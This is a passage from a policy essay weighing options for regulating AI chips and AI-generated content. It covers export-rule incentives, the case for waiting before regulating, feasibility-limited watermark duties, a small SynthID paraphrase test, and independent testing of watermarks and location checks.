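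Burga's precedent is a 2016 rule that exempted sensitive data from export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard. Cloud companies adopted the standard and now advertise it. The rule is a good example of a reward changing behaviour, but companies could already buy strong encryption, so the rule did not have to bring about a new technology.

The rule would also depend on BIS's ability to tell a secure chip from an insecure one. Burga would make chipmakers prove their own claims, and the Defense Department and NIST would help check them. This carries the same risk as Ofcom's reliance on documents to assess message scanners.

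### Waiting, or requiring only what is feasible

Another option is to wait. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank sceptical of early AI regulation, argues that waiting has value because a regulator can learn more before imposing costs it can't undo. It cites a 2004 American law on commercial spaceflight that delayed detailed passenger safety rules until companies had enough flights to learn from, unless there was a serious accident. Winter and Bullock give an example of regulating too early, a 1992 law on home audio recording that personal computers made almost obsolete.

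The value of waiting depends on how hard the rule is to reverse. The government could drop a software location check with an update, so it loses little by starting early. A hardware module stays in data centres for years, so better evidence is worth waiting for. But the regulator learns from waiting only if somebody produces that evidence. Rocket companies learned by flying, whereas BIS can't watch smugglers try to defeat a module that doesn't exist, and meanwhile exporters keep shipping chips without one. Waiting makes sense for hardware only if the government uses the time to pay people to build prototypes and try to break them.

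Legislators can also act now but require only what is technically feasible, as the EU did with AI-generated content. Its AI Act requires companies to mark such content in a machine-detectable form, using methods that are effective and robust as far as technically feasible. California's SB 942 similarly limits its requirement that marks be extremely hard to remove. This kind of duty fully answers Fuller's objection because it can't require the impossible.

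The drawback is that the duty may demand very little. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, point out that neither law sets a numerical threshold, so it is hard to show that a company has failed to comply. A company can announce a weak mark and claim credit for it. Nemecek and colleagues tested a version of Google's SynthID, which hides a statistical pattern in AI-written text, on five short passages. The detector recognised four of the five originals, but none of the ten versions that another AI model had paraphrased or summarised. The test was tiny and used one model, and the originals passed only narrowly, so it is weak evidence of how well SynthID works in general. It does show how a mark could satisfy the wording of the law and still be lost when someone rewrites the text.

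The Chip Security Act also limits its duty to what is feasible, but Commerce, not the company, decides what that means. This is an advantage if Commerce tests the options against people trying to beat them. Nemecek and colleagues propose something similar for watermarks, with shared tests of how well a watermark resists removal and independent auditors who can query a detector without seeing how it works. They would also limit the number of queries, because an attacker who can test a detector repeatedly will learn how to evade it. Commerce would face the same problem if it published exactly which replies pass a location check. It could publish the level of resistance it requires, such as a minimum cost of defeating each chip, and keep the details of the attacks used in testing secret.
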